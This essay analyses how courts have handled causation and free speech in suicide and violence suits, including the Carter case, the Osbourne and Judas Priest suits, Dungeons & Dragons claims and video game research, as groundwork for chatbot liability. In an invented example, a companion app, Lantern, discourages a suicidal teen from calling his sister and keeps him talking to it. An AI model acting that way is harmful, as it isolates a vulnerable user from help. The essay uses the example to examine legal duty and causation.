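Courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, a later act that breaks the legal link between the defendant's conduct and the death. The rule rests on the idea that the person who died made a free choice. Courts have made exceptions where the defendant's wrongdoing caused a mental state in which the person could not resist the impulse. They have also held hospitals and jails responsible for failing to protect people in their custody they knew were at risk. States differ in how broadly they apply these exceptions.

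The reasoning in *Weirum* points towards a broader exception. KHJ blamed the teenagers' driving, but the court held that a defendant remains liable despite other people's reaction if the danger of that reaction is what made the defendant's conduct careless. If the same principle applied to suicide, a company that carelessly increased the risk of suicide could not avoid liability just because the death was a suicide. However, the teenagers in *Weirum* killed somebody else, so the court did not have to consider the suicide rule.

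The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts considered free choice in a criminal case, *Commonwealth v. Michelle Carter*, in 2016 and again in 2019. Carter was 17 and her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, was 18. They rarely met and kept in touch mostly by text and phone. Roy had attempted suicide several times but had stopped or sought help each time. Carter at first urged him to get treatment. Later she helped him plan his death, pressed him to go through with it and rebuked him for delaying. In July 2014 Roy began another attempt and then broke it off. Two months later, Carter texted a friend that he had been scared and that she had told him to go back. She had stayed on the phone with Roy and had not called for help.

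The trial judge found that Carter's conduct over the previous two weeks had been reckless but had not caused the death. The judge regarded Roy as the cause of his own actions until he broke off the attempt. In the judge's view, that interrupted the chain of events, and Carter's instruction then overcame Roy's will. The higher court had allowed the charge to proceed in 2016, rejecting the argument that Roy's return was necessarily an independent act. In 2019 it upheld the conviction for involuntary manslaughter, though it called legal causation in cases of suicide "an incredibly complex inquiry".

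Roy had saved himself in earlier attempts, which is good evidence that the instruction made a difference. He might have tried again another day, but the trial judge rightly considered that irrelevant because the question was what caused this death. The weak point in the evidence is that nobody recorded the call. Hundreds of saved messages established the relationship, but the court had to rely on Carter's own later account for the words it found had caused the death.

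Carter's free speech argument failed because Massachusetts prosecuted her for manslaughter, a crime that does not single out speech. The court held that her words were integral to that crime. It also distinguished coercion from encouragement and stressed that the ruling did not apply to general discussion of suicide or to someone supporting a terminally ill adult. As early as 1816, a Massachusetts judge had told a jury that advice alone could make someone guilty of homicide. The defendant in that case was a prisoner tried for urging a man in the next cell to kill himself, and the jury acquitted him.

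### One case through all the tests

Suppose Daniel, a 17-year-old in California, talks to the invented app Lantern every night for five months. He tells it that he has felt suicidal twice, and that both times he phoned his sister, who came and stayed with him until he felt safe. One night he writes that he is about to phone her again. Lantern replies that she is tired of his problems and that he should stay and talk to it instead. He does not phone her, and he attempts suicide that night. He survives with a permanent injury, and his family sues the company.

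The company says it has no duty to rescue its users. The family answers that Lantern made Daniel's position worse, just as KHJ had made the roads more dangerous. Company records show that thousands of users mention suicide every week, so a jury could find that the company should have foreseen an injury like Daniel's.

*Winter* is an obstacle to any claim that Lantern expressed a cruel idea. The family has a better argument that the company designed Lantern to prolong conversations and gave it no way of directing a suicidal user to a person. The company replies that any such claim is really about Lantern's words, which the First Amendment protects. The family can't rely on incitement, because suicide is not a crime and nobody at the company wanted Daniel to attempt it. Lantern also gave him no instructions. The family therefore has to persuade the judge that they are suing over the design,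 or that the rule in *Weirum* applies.

Their evidence on cause in fact is strong. Daniel had phoned his sister twice before and come to no harm, and he had just written that he was going to call her again. His long depression, which the company points to, does not disprove causation if a phone call would have prevented the attempt. The case would be much weaker if his sister had been on a flight that night and unable to answer.

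Finally, the company relies on the suicide rule. Daniel was not in its custody, and one unkind reply is much less than the pressure Carter put on Roy. The family argues that the design was careless because of the risk of suicide. A court could reasonably agree with either side. But if the judge had already accepted the company's First Amendment argument, no jury would have heard about the sister. The newspapers would report that the family had lost, although the evidence that Lantern contributed to Daniel's injury would be as strong as before.

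### What the successful cases have in common

The defendants in these cases had different states of mind. KHJ was careless, Carter was reckless, Melchert-Dinkel acted on purpose and Paladin conceded its intent. They used words in more similar ways. Four features recur, although no court has made them into a test and only *Carter* and *Melchert-Dinkel* have all four.

- **Direct address.** Carter and Melchert-Dinkel wrote to one person and received answers. KHJ broadcast to a whole city, and Paladin sold a book to anyone who wanted it.
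- **Knowledge of the particular person.** Carter knew about Roy's earlier attempts, and Drybrough had told Melchert-Dinkel about his doubts and fears. KHJ knew that its listeners were young and that some were chasing the car, but it did not know who they were.
- **Specific help.** Melchert-Dinkel gave instructions, Paladin published them and Carter helped Roy plan. KHJ told drivers where to go next, which helped them join the chase.
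- **Persistence.** Carter returned to the subject for days, and Melchert-Dinkel kept writing to Drybrough for about three weeks, including when he wavered. KHJ repeated its announcements while the chase was under way. A printed manual cannot follow up with a reader who has put it down.

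## Rock lyrics and role-playing games in court

Families who sued over songs had to link a recording made for the general public to one listener's death. In the three best-known suits, their lawyers began with the lyrics. When it became clear that the First Amendment would protect the lyrics, they turned to messages supposedly hidden in the recordings. Only one of the three suits went to trial. The trial was about the hidden messages, and its findings have little to do with anything a listener could consciously hear.

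### Ozzy Osbourne and "Suicide Solution"

John McCollum, a 19-year-old from Indio, California, died by suicide in October 1984 after listening for hours to albums by the heavy metal singer Ozzy Osbourne. He had a drinking problem and serious emotional difficulties. His parents sued Osbourne, CBS Records and several others, mainly over the song "Suicide Solution", which they said presented suicide as the only way out.

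The trial judge, John Cole, rejected the claims about the lyrics but agreed to hear evidence of a low-pitched hum on the records, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suit Alleges 'Hidden' Osbourne Suicide Lyrics*. The family's lawyer then added a claim about hidden words. The final complaint alleged that words were sung at one and a half times normal speed during a 28-second instrumental break, and that tones affected the listener's mental state. Osbourne's lawyer denied there were hidden lyrics, and CBS denied adding a hum. The complaint also claimed that Osbourne had a "special relationship" with his fans because he often sang about himself and addressed the listener as "you". Cole dismissed the suit in December 1986, remarking that it read "more like a novel than a legal pleading", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suit Claiming Ozzy Osbourne Song Led to Suicide Dismissed* (1986).

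The California Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal in *McCollum v. CBS, Inc.* (Croskey, 1988). It held that the songs were not incitement, because Osbourne had not intended them to bring about an imminent suicide and they were not likely to cause one. The lyrics contained no instruction to do anything at a particular time, and McCollum had not been listening to "Suicide Solution" when he died. The court added that reasonable people do not mistake lyrics for literal commands. That is true, but it does not really address the family's complaint, which was about listeners who were in no state to be reasonable. The court itself called McCollum's response to the music irrational.

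The family would have lost even without the First Amendment. They relied on *Weirum*, the radio contest case, to argue that Osbourne and CBS owed their listeners a duty of care. Croskey answered that the radio station had urged people on while they were driving, whereas Osbourne had recorded these songs years earlier, with "no dynamic interaction with, or live importuning of, particular listeners". That distinction would help a chatbot's maker much less, because a chatbot replies to its user. The claims of intentional harm also failed, because nobody alleged that the defendants wanted a listener to die, and California's law against aiding a suicide requires direct participation in it.

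The court weighed no evidence about cause, because at this stage it had to assume that the family's allegations were true. It called the death unforeseeable and only distantly connected with the recordings, though it had heard nothing about how Osbourne's other listeners fared. It said it was demanding a very high degree of foreseeability because liability would burden artistic expression.

A second suit over the same song got a little further. Michael Waller died in Georgia in May 1986, aged 16. His parents first described the words in the instrumental break as audible, then amended their complaint to call the same words subliminal, meaning too faint to notice consciously. The federal judge thought that a subliminal message would deserve little or no First Amendment protection, and so let the family look for evidence of one.

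According to *Waller v. Osbourne* (Fitzpatrick, 1991), the defendants handed over the master tapes, which the family had called the only way to confirm that the message existed. The family's main expert, who had already examined the song for the McCollums, concluded that the words were audible but mostly unintelligible, and therefore not subliminal. The family's other expert, a computer science lecturer, reported a subliminal message but had found it by slowing the song down and listening. Fitzpatrick compared interpreting such sounds to "spotting objects in cloud formations".

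Without a subliminal message, the family had to prove incitement, and they failed for much the same reasons as the McCollums. Nobody had alleged that Waller died immediately after listening. The judge did weigh evidence in this case, but only about what was on the tape. Fitzpatrick suggested that an addiction to such music "could be another step in a path to self destruction", but he said that whether the album fitted this description was irrelevant, and he ruled for Osbourne. The Eleventh Circuit affirmed the ruling without giving reasons in *Waller v. Osbourne* (1992). Later that year the Supreme Court declined to revive either this suit or another from Georgia over the same song, according to the Los Angeles Times' *POP/ROCK* (1992).

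### The Judas Priest trial

In December 1985 two friends in Sparks, Nevada, attempted suicide together after listening to the British heavy metal band Judas Priest. Raymond Belknap, 18, died. James Vance, 20, survived with severe injuries and died in 1988. Their families sued the band and CBS. According to The Village Voice's *The Sad, Strange Tale of Judas Priest* (2020), the families first blamed the lyrics and only later subliminal messages. By the trial, they claimed that the words "Do it", hidden seven times in one song on the 1978 album *Stained Class*, had set off the attempt.

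The psychologist Timothy Moore, who testified for the defense, described the trial in Skeptical Inquirer in 1996. Before the trial began, Judge Jerry Carr Whitehead ruled that the First Amendment does not protect subliminal messages, because people who do not know they are receiving a message can neither argue with it nor avoid it. His ruling removed the First Amendment obstacle that had stopped the McCollums. Whitehead tried the case without a jury in July 1990.

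The words "do it" mean nothing unless the listener already has something in mind to do. The families could not blame the audible lyrics for suggesting suicide, because the First Amendment protected those lyrics. They had to argue instead that both men were already suicidal and that the hidden words had triggered an existing impulse. Their strongest witness was Howard Shevrin, who had studied subliminal perception for more than twenty years. Shevrin argued that people can refuse a command they hear, but mistake a hidden one for an impulse of their own. Questioned before the trial about the basis for this opinion, he cited hundreds of experiments. When a defense lawyer asked him to name one, he eventually mentioned three or four. In Moore's view, none of them came close to showing that a subliminal command had influenced anyone's motives.

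Whitehead agreed with the families that the record contained subliminal sounds resembling "Do it". But he found that they were an accident, produced when a singer's breath coincided with a guitar chord, and that they had not caused the attempt. The research did not establish that subliminal stimuli could "precipitate conduct of this magnitude", and the strongest evidence showed only anxiety, distress or tension. He added that other factors explained what the two men did. According to the defense's clinical psychologist, both had long histories of drug abuse, failure at school and unemployment, both came from violent homes, and Belknap had attempted suicide before.

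The finding that subliminal messages cannot have the alleged effect is about general causation, and the evidence supported it well. The finding about the men's histories is about specific causation and would prove little by itself, since the families had said the men were at high risk. The histories count against the families mainly because nobody had shown that subliminal messages could affect anyone in the way they alleged.

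Moore thought Whitehead had conceded too much. A sound too faint to notice may also be too faint for the brain to register, and neither side had tested whether listeners registered this one. The families' evidence was also inconsistent. A school counsellor testified that Vance had spoken of getting a message from the record to "just do it". If Vance had consciously heard the words, they were not subliminal, and Shevrin's explanation could not apply. Moore was a witness for the winning side, but the passages he quotes from the judgment support his account of what Whitehead decided.

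Whitehead's findings on cause therefore concern only two words, which nobody could consciously hear. He did not have to decide whether the audible songs had affected two distressed young men, because the law protected those songs whatever their effect. Summaries of the case sometimes blur this distinction. An abstract on suicideinfo.ca reports that the judge thought the music might have had a toxic influence but ruled that its sounds and words were protected speech. That may be a fair account of his view of the audible songs, but the subliminal claim failed because the families could not prove it.

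### Experiments on hidden messages

The families' lawyers also said the album contained satanic incantations when played backwards, according to Time's *Did The Music Say Do It?*. Preachers had been warning parents about such messages since the early 1980s, saying young people absorbed them unconsciously when the record was played normally. Don Read, another defense witness, had already tested this idea.

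Vokey and Read (1985), in *Subliminal Messages*, played recorded speech backwards to 65 psychology students and asked them about it. The students did well on questions about the sound of the voice and badly on questions about the meaning.

| What the students judged | Correct answers | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the speaker was male or female | 98.9% | 50% |
| Whether two passages had the same speaker | 78.5% | 50% |
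| Whether the language was English, French or German | 46.7% | 33.3% |
| Whether a sentence was a question or a statement | 52.1% | 50% |
| Whether a sentence made sense | 45.2% | 50% |
| Whether two sentences had the same meaning | 44.8% | 50% |
| Whether a line was a nursery rhyme, Christian, satanic, pornographic or an advertisement | 19.4% | 20% |

The students scored slightly but significantly below chance on two of the questions about meaning. Something in the sound may have misled them, but they had not understood the sentences.

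Because the preachers worried about unconscious influence, Vokey and Read also tested for an effect on behaviour. They played backward sentences containing homophones such as "reed" and then read out a spelling test. Earlier research had found that hearing such a word in a normal sentence makes people more likely to choose the rarer spelling later, even if they do not remember hearing it. The backward sentences had no such effect.

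Research by Vokey and Read suggests that whole congregations heard Satan on rock records because preachers told them beforehand what they would hear. Vokey and Read searched a reversed reading of Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem *Jabberwocky* for anything that sounded like English, and found phrases including "I saw Satan". Students who knew what to listen for usually heard the phrases too. After the students had heard the passage five times, the experimenters gave them a new phrase to listen for. Some 83% then heard it, and about four in five of those had not noticed it before.

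Vokey and Read complained mainly that people took the presence of a message as proof of its effect. Journalists reported that the professors had found no satanic messages in rock music, but the two had never looked for any. Arkansas legislators had passed a bill to put warning labels on records with backward messages. After a local newspaper put the research on its front page, the bill went back to the state senate, which defeated it.

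These were small experiments on students, with brief exposure and harmless behaviour, and backward speech differs from a faint "Do it". The psychologist Anthony Pratkanis gave trial evidence that bears more directly on Shevrin's theory. He had found that self-help tapes with hidden messages did not work. People who buy such tapes already want to change, so if a hidden command could strengthen an existing wish, the tapes should have helped. The argument over milder effects continued, and an article from the Center for Inquiry (1999) suggested that subliminal persuasion might be less far-fetched than sceptics had supposed. However, the article started from advertising, and choosing a brand of cola is very different from attempting suicide.

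### Troubled teenagers may choose the music

These experiments do not show whether heavy metal fans were worse off than other teenagers, or why. One of the preachers, Gary Greenwald, claimed that rock listeners had higher rates of drug abuse, crime and promiscuity than other people. Vokey and Read pointed out that this comparison was confounded by age, because rock listeners tended to be young, and young people differ from older people in many ways unrelated to music.

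Comparing teenagers only with other teenagers would remove that problem but not self-selection, the tendency of certain kinds of people to seek out a thing. The Judas Priest families' own lawyer, Kenneth McKenna, made this point on the first day of the trial when he said, according to Ultimate Classic Rock's *The Day Judas Priest Went on Trial for Subliminal Lyrics*, that chess players and science students did not listen to heavy metal, and that its audience was "the dropouts, the drug and alcohol abusers". The McCollums had also alleged that Osbourne set out to appeal to troubled adolescents.

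An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that 10% of troubled teenagers and 1% of other teenagers harm themselves in a given year, whatever they listen to. Suppose also that half of metal fans are troubled, compared with a tenth of teenagers who aren't fans. Then 5.5% of fans will harm themselves, against 1.9% of non-fans. The relative risk is nearly 3, even though the music has no effect.

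McKenna, however, described the audience this way to argue that a company selling to vulnerable people should take more care. That argument is reasonable as far as it goes. A product can both attract vulnerable people and harm them, as alcohol does, so self-selection does not show that it is safe. But because of self-selection, a high suicide rate among fans would not by itself be evidence that the music was harmful. Researchers would need to compare fans with teenagers who were equally troubled before the fans took up the music. If they measured the trouble only afterwards, it might include harm done by the music, and adjusting for it could hide that harm.

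### Patricia Pulling and Dungeons & Dragons

In Dungeons & Dragons, people sit around a table and play characters in an imaginary ancient world. One of them, the Dungeon Master, narrates the adventure, and the players roll dice to determine what happens. The American company TSR published the game.

Irving Pulling, a high school student in Virginia known as Bink, died by suicide in June 1982. Wilson's *Demons & Devils* (2019) recounts that his mother, Patricia Pulling, came to blame Dungeons & Dragons, in which he had been heavily involved. The family sued his school principal for $1 million. In 1984 they sued two teachers, the game's manufacturer and its inventor for $10 million, alleging that a teacher who played the game had put a "curse" on Bink. A county judge dismissed both suits, and the family appealed the first dismissal, according to Education Week's *News Updates* (1984). The judge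 found that the larger suit stated no valid claim under Virginia law, so the court did not have to decide whether a game could contribute to a suicide.

Pulling had more success outside the courts. She founded Bothered About Dungeons & Dragons in 1983, the year stories of secret Satanic cults began to spread. *Game Hysteria and the Truth* (Stackpole, 1989), which defends the games and criticises Pulling's methods, describes claims then circulating that the games were primers in the occult and had drawn more than 100 people into murder, mayhem and suicide. In *The Attacks on Role-Playing Games*, Cardwell (1994) counted 111 Associated Press and United Press International stories from 1979 to 1992 that mentioned role-playing games. Almost all of them named only Dungeons & Dragons, although there were many other role-playing games.

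Evidence about players was scarce and poor. Education Week (1985) reported that a San Francisco group for gifted children had surveyed its 3,900 members about Dungeons & Dragons. About 82% replied, and the group found no family that had had a problem with the game. However, the group openly favoured the game, and the reported result does not separate children who played from those who did not. Suicide is also so rare that a survey of about 3,200 families would probably include no recent case even if the game doubled the risk. The survey suggests that most families who knew the game had no problem with it, but it does not show that the game never hurt anyone. In the same article, a parent whose son had died by suicide rejected the idea that Dungeons & Dragons or any other game was responsible.

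### *Watters v. TSR*

Sheila Watters sued TSR, the publisher of Dungeons & Dragons, after her son, Johnny Burnett, died by suicide in 1987. She said he had become so absorbed in the game that he lost touch with reality and control of his own will. The trial judge, Johnstone, ruled for TSR on First Amendment grounds in *Memorandum Opinion* (1989). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit preferred to avoid the constitutional question. Nelson's opinion for that court, *Watters v. TSR, Inc.* (1990), upheld the result under Kentucky's ordinary negligence law, which required the court to discuss the game and the boy.

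Watters argued that TSR should have kept the game away from "mentally fragile persons" and warned players about it. Nelson replied that the only practical way to keep it from every fragile person was to stop selling it. TSR had sold more than a million copies, and there was no sign that the booklets even mentioned suicide. A manufacturer has to warn people only about dangers it knows of, and Watters's only evidence of danger was her one-sentence statement that she had since read about it in newspapers and other publications. The court itself found two decisions that mentioned such claims, both in cases where people accused of killings had brought up the game.

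Nelson also reasoned that if Burnett's own mother had not foreseen his suicide, there was no reason to suppose that TSR had. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a publisher can receive reports from thousands of players and may see a pattern that no parent could. The conclusion was still right on the evidence, because Watters did not show that TSR had received any such reports.

Her claim also failed under the traditional rule that suicide is a superseding cause. Burnett had not been in TSR's care, and nobody offered evidence that he was psychotic or unable to resist an impulse. He went to school, delivered newspapers and had never given his mother any trouble.

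The court came closest to addressing cause when it remarked that there was no way of knowing whether Burnett would have lived if he had never played. That was a fair comment on this record, which contained no psychiatrist's report and no explanation of his state of mind. It would go too far as a general principle, because every but-for question asks about something that did not happen, and courts answer such questions all the time. Nelson also went beyond the evidence by stating that the death "surely" was not the fault of the game's manufacturer, because TSR had not proved that, even though Watters had failed to prove her case.

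### How the rulings compare

The plaintiffs' defeats were not fully independent of one another. The courts in *McCollum*, *Waller* and *Watters* all cited and followed the same two earlier decisions, in which courts had refused to hold broadcasters responsible. One case involved a boy who killed a neighbour after watching a great deal of violent television, and the other a child who was partly blinded while copying a sound effect from a television programme.

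Judges also had a reason to end these suits before trial. Croskey approved of ending the McCollums' case promptly because the prospect of a long lawsuit can itself discourage people from speaking. CBS won the Judas Priest case, but one of its lawyers told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that the defense had cost it hundreds of thousands of dollars. Of these five suits, only *Vance* produced findings on cause after a full trial.

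| Suit | What the family blamed | Test the claim failed | Did the court weigh evidence of cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pulling* (1984) | Dungeons & Dragons, including a "curse" | No valid claim under state law | No |
| *McCollum* (1988) | Osbourne's lyrics, hidden words and tones | First Amendment, duty of care and intent | No; the court assumed that the allegations were true |
| *Watters* (1990) | Absorption in Dungeons & Dragons | Foreseeability, and suicide as a superseding cause | Hardly; the family offered almost none |
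| *Vance* (1990) | Subliminal words on a Judas Priest album | Cause, after a full trial | Yes, but only for the subliminal words |
| *Waller* (1991) | Osbourne's lyrics and an alleged subliminal message | First Amendment | No; it weighed evidence only on whether the message existed |

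## Violent video games: lawsuits and research

In 2002, three federal courts dismissed suits that blamed video games for killings by teenagers. The families could argue that a player takes part in the violence on the screen, which parents who sued over songs could not, but the argument failed each time. Psychologists and economists have spent decades testing whether violent games make people violent, so there is far more evidence about games than about heavy metal or Dungeons & Dragons.

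### Three dismissals in 2002

In December 1997, 14-year-old Michael Carneal shot dead three students at his high school in Paducah, Kentucky. He regularly played shooting games such as *Doom* and *Quake*, and he owned a video of *The Basketball Diaries*, a film in which a student dreams of killing his classmates. The victims' parents sued the companies behind the games, the film and several websites, alleging that this material had desensitized Carneal to violence. The Sixth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their suit in *James v. Meow Media, Inc.* (2002). Judge Boggs wrote that it was "simply too far a leap" from shooting characters on a screen, as millions of people do, to shooting people in a classroom.

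Boggs admitted that this looked like "little more than an assertion". Mental health experts could plausibly explain how violent games affect some players, he wrote, and it was not "utter craziness" to predict that someone like Carneal existed. He therefore relied on policy. People can normally assume that others will not commit crimes, and making a company pay for a murder would suggest that the murderer was not fully responsible. Damages for the effect of ideas would also raise serious First Amendment problems. These arguments concern who should bear the loss, and they would apply even if the games had influenced Carneal.

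Boggs considered an exception for defendants who give a criminal the means to commit a crime. In every such case he found, the defendant had known that a particular person was dangerous, whereas the game companies "had no idea Carneal even existed". A chatbot company that stores its users' conversations might find it harder to claim such ignorance. The Supreme Court declined to hear the parents' appeal in January 2003 (Education Week, 2003).

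*Sanders v. Acclaim Entertainment, Inc.* (2002), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, arose from the 1999 attack on Columbine High School, in which two students killed twelve other students and a teacher, William Sanders. Sanders's widow and stepchildren sued many of the same companies. Judge Babcock held that the companies owed no duty of care because all four factors he considered favoured them: whether they could have foreseen the harm, how useful their work was to society, how hard it would be to guard against the harm, and what would follow from making them do so. He also ruled that the killers' crimes were a superseding cause, so the family would have lost even if the companies had owed a duty.

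The Sanders family alleged that the games had trained the killers to aim and fire a gun. Teaching a skill is different from giving someone ideas, since a flight simulator can teach someone to land an aircraft without persuading them of anything. Babcock quoted the allegation but did not address it separately, and treated the alleged defect as one in the games' "thoughts, ideas and messages", which are not products under strict liability.

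The interactivity argument got its fullest hearing in *Wilson v. Midway Games, Incorporated*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut. Noah Wilson was 13 when a friend killed him in 1997. His mother alleged that the friend was addicted to the fighting game *Mortal Kombat* and believed he was one of its characters. She argued that the technology and ideas in such a game were so closely combined that they formed a product. Judge Arterton answered that films had also been a technological advance, and that it was the pictures that affected people, whether they watched them or controlled them. Interactivity helped the company's free speech defense because, by the mother's account, it made the story and the fighting more vivid.

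Arterton declined to dismiss the emotional distress claims for lack of duty or causation. The complaint had alleged a good deal about foreseeability, and she thought duty and causation needed a fuller record. She then dismissed the case on First Amendment grounds, even assuming that *Mortal Kombat* had caused the death. In a footnote she called the research "somewhat equivocal". Like most of the rulings on songs, these three rulings provide little evidence about harm. The courts also did not reach their views independently, since Boggs and Babcock both relied on *Watters*, the Dungeons & Dragons case, and Babcock also followed the trial court's ruling in *James*.

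### The Supreme Court looks at the studies

In 2005 California banned the sale or rental of violent video games to anyone under 18 without a parent's help, with fines of up to $1,000. The industry sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down by seven votes to two in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Because the law restricted speech based on its content, California had to show that it was necessary to solve an actual problem. The state conceded that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to children, but argued that legislators could predict one from competing studies.

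Justice Scalia, writing for five justices, made three criticisms of those studies. Nearly all of them showed correlation rather than cause. The effects were tiny, such as feeling more aggressive or making louder noises a few minutes after playing. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". Finally, California's main expert, the psychologist Craig Anderson, had testified that violent games had about the same effect as television violence, and had acknowledged finding the same effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons and even a picture of a gun. California did not restrict such cartoons or pictures, which made Scalia doubt that preventing harm was its real purpose.

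The point about correlation is only partly fair. As Justice Breyer noted in dissent, some researchers had randomly assigned people to play a violent or a non-violent game, which is a good way to show cause. But such an experiment shows only that the game caused whatever the researchers measured. If they measured which letter a child chose to complete a word, the result is very weak evidence of whether the child will hit anyone.

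Scalia wrote that the games might present a problem, but that a state bears the risk of uncertainty when it restricts speech, and "ambiguous proof will not suffice". A family in an ordinary civil suit has to show only that its claim is more likely true than not. Calvert, Bunker and Bissell suggest that the majority set too high a standard for social science evidence. Whether or not they are right, a state can fail to meet that standard even when there is some harm.

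### Is playing different from reading?

California had argued that games are special because the player takes part in the violence and decides how it turns out. Scalia replied that children had been choosing their own endings in adventure books since at least 1969, and that all good literature draws readers in, so the difference was one of degree rather than kind. He also listed earlier alarms about cheap novels, films, radio plays and comic books. This argument from history has the same weakness already noted in FIRE's list of past panics.

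Justice Alito agreed with the result because he thought the law was too vague, but he disagreed with this reasoning. He warned against assuming that a new technology is "fundamentally the same as some older thing". He wrote that a book can offer only a few alternative plots, while a game offers many choices. He contrasted reading about the axe murder in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment* with playing the killer, deciding whether to strike and swinging the axe. Even a group of game developers on the industry's side had told the court that games were "far more concretely interactive" than literature. Alito was surely right that the two experiences differ, but this doesn't show that they affect behaviour differently, and he claimed only that they might.

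Breyer went further and said interactive games were likely to do more harm than films or books. He argued that games teach by repetition and reward, which is why the armed forces train soldiers with them. He cited professional bodies, including the American Psychological Association, and listed studies on both sides in two appendices. He admitted he lacked the expertise to say which side was right, and would have deferred to the legislature.

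One of the studies he cited tested interactivity directly. Polman, de Castro and van Aken (2008) had some children play a violent game while others watched the same game being played, so both groups saw similar violence but only one controlled it. The researchers then asked classmates which children had been aggressive during free play. Boys who had played were more aggressive than boys who had only watched, but girls showed no such difference. The evidence is weak because the study included only 57 children, but the design is good because it isolates the feature that supposedly makes games dangerous. Most of the research compared violent games with other games, which cannot show whether taking part matters.

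### What a burst of noise can measure

Psychologists cannot let volunteers injure one another, so they measure aggression with substitutes. In the competitive reaction time task, a volunteer who has just played a game is told to race someone in another room to press a button. The winner of each round punishes the loser with a blast of noise, choosing its loudness and length. Usually there is no opponent, and the researchers have decided in advance who wins. If people who played a violent game choose louder blasts, the researchers conclude that the game made them more aggressive.

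This conclusion has several problems. A volunteer who chooses a loud blast is following the rules of a contest and may only want to distract a rival. The games compared also tend to differ in more than violence. Adachi and Willoughby (2011) found that violent games did not increase aggressive behaviour when compared with equally competitive non-violent games, but that more competitive games did, whether or not they were violent.

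Scoring is another problem, because researchers can use the volume of the blasts, their length, the two combined, the first blast only or the average of them all. Elson and colleagues (2014), in *Press CRTT to Measure Aggressive Behavior*, rescored their own experiments in several ways and got conflicting results from the same data. Elson later counted more than 150 scoring methods in the published research. Suppose a game has no effect and a researcher tries 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one will seem to show an effect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Scores from one task are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

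Journals are also more likely to publish positive results. In 2010 Anderson and colleagues pooled the available research and found a correlation of about 0.2 between violent games and aggressive behaviour, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They called the games a causal risk factor for long-term harm. Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder (2017) reanalysed that work and found signs that experiments with negative results were missing. After they corrected for this, the effect on aggressive behaviour in experiments was very small. Kepes, Bushman and Anderson (2017) replied that other corrections reduced the effect without removing it. Statistical corrections can only estimate what unpublished studies found, so this dispute is hard to settle without new research.

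### Following children over time

Researchers who follow the same children for months or years can ask about real fights. They can also account for how aggressive each child was at the start, which reduces the problem of self-selection. The strongest evidence for an effect comes from Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018), who combined 24 such studies covering more than 17,000 participants. The studies lasted from three months to four years, and their participants' average ages ranged from 9 to 19.

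Prescott and colleagues found that children who played more violent games went on to become slightly more physically aggressive than their earlier behaviour predicted. The standardized effect was 0.11, which fell to 0.08 when the researchers also adjusted for every other factor the studies had recorded. With an effect of 0.08, a child whose violent play is one standard deviation above average would end up 0.08 of a standard deviation more aggressive, enough to move an otherwise average child up about three places in a ranking of 100 children.

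People disagree about how to interpret such a small number. Prescott and colleagues argue that the effect is real because it appeared consistently and remained after adjustment. Small average effects can matter when millions of children play, as in the invented Lantern case. But adjusting for the recorded factors removed about a quarter of the effect, and unrecorded factors, such as trouble at home, might account for some or all of the rest. Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020) combined 28 studies of about 21,000 young people and found a correlation of 0.06. They noted that better-designed studies tended to find smaller effects, and concluded that the long-term effect was too small to matter.

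To keep themselves from choosing among results, Przybylski and Weinstein (2019) submitted the hypotheses and planned analysis for *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* to a journal before they had results, and the journal agreed to publish whatever they found. They surveyed 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and a parent or carer of each. The teenagers named the games they had played, and the researchers used official age ratings to judge how violent the games were. The parents and carers reported on the teenagers' aggressive behaviour. When one person answers both sets of questions, a tendency to exaggerate can create a correlation by itself.

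They found no link between violent games and aggression. A study of this size would almost certainly detect a correlation of 0.2, the figure from 2010, but would miss one of 0.08 more than a quarter of the time. The result is therefore strong evidence against the older, larger estimate and much weaker evidence against Prescott's. The study also surveyed participants only once, so it could not track changes in their behaviour.

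In a rarer long-term experiment, Kühn and colleagues (2019) assigned 77 adults to play the violent *Grand Theft Auto V*, the peaceful *The Sims 3* or nothing for two months. They found no meaningful differences in aggression afterwards. Random assignment prevents self-selection, but a study of 77 people could easily miss a small effect, and adults may not react as children do.

### Game releases and crime

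Economists have studied whether violent crime changes when violent games are released. Large numbers of people start playing at once, on a date the publisher chose regardless of their moods, so a release works a little like an experiment. If violent games quickly made people attack others, violent crime should rise when a popular one comes out.

Cunningham, Engelstätter and Ward (2016), in *Violent Video Games and Violent Crime*, compared weekly sales of popular games with weekly crime reports in the United States. They used reviewers' scores to identify changes in sales unrelated to crime, since a game may sell well simply because it is good. They found no increase in violent crime and some sign of a decrease. Markey, Markey and French (2015) likewise found no rise in serious assaults or homicides after the release of well-known violent games. One explanation is that people playing at home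 are not out getting into fights.

Crime figures mostly cover adults, but Suziedelyte (2021) used game release dates to study American children. She found no increase in violence against other people, although parents reported that children were more likely to damage things. This would be consistent with games agitating some children without making them dangerous.

These studies measure the outcome that worried people, but they have two limitations. They detect effects over weeks or months, whereas the parents in *James* alleged what Boggs called a "glacial process of personality development". They also cannot detect a very rare effect. Suppose a game sells five million copies and drives one player in a million to kill somebody. That would add five murders, too few to notice when American police record more than a thousand homicides a month. The crime figures are strong evidence against the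 idea that violent games make players in general more violent, but they cannot rule out that a game affected one unusual boy.

The American Psychological Association has narrowed its claim about violent games. In 2005 it said that they increase aggressive behaviour, and Breyer relied on that statement. In 2020 it still saw a small, reliable link between violent games and outcomes such as yelling and pushing, but said there was not enough evidence to blame games for violent behaviour. Researchers now disagree mainly about whether a very small association is causal and whether it matters.

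### Lessons for research on chatbots

The apparent effect of violent video games shrank as research methods improved. That is no reason to expect the same with chatbots, since better research on smoking and lung cancer strengthened the case against cigarettes. The improved methods can also be used to study chatbots.

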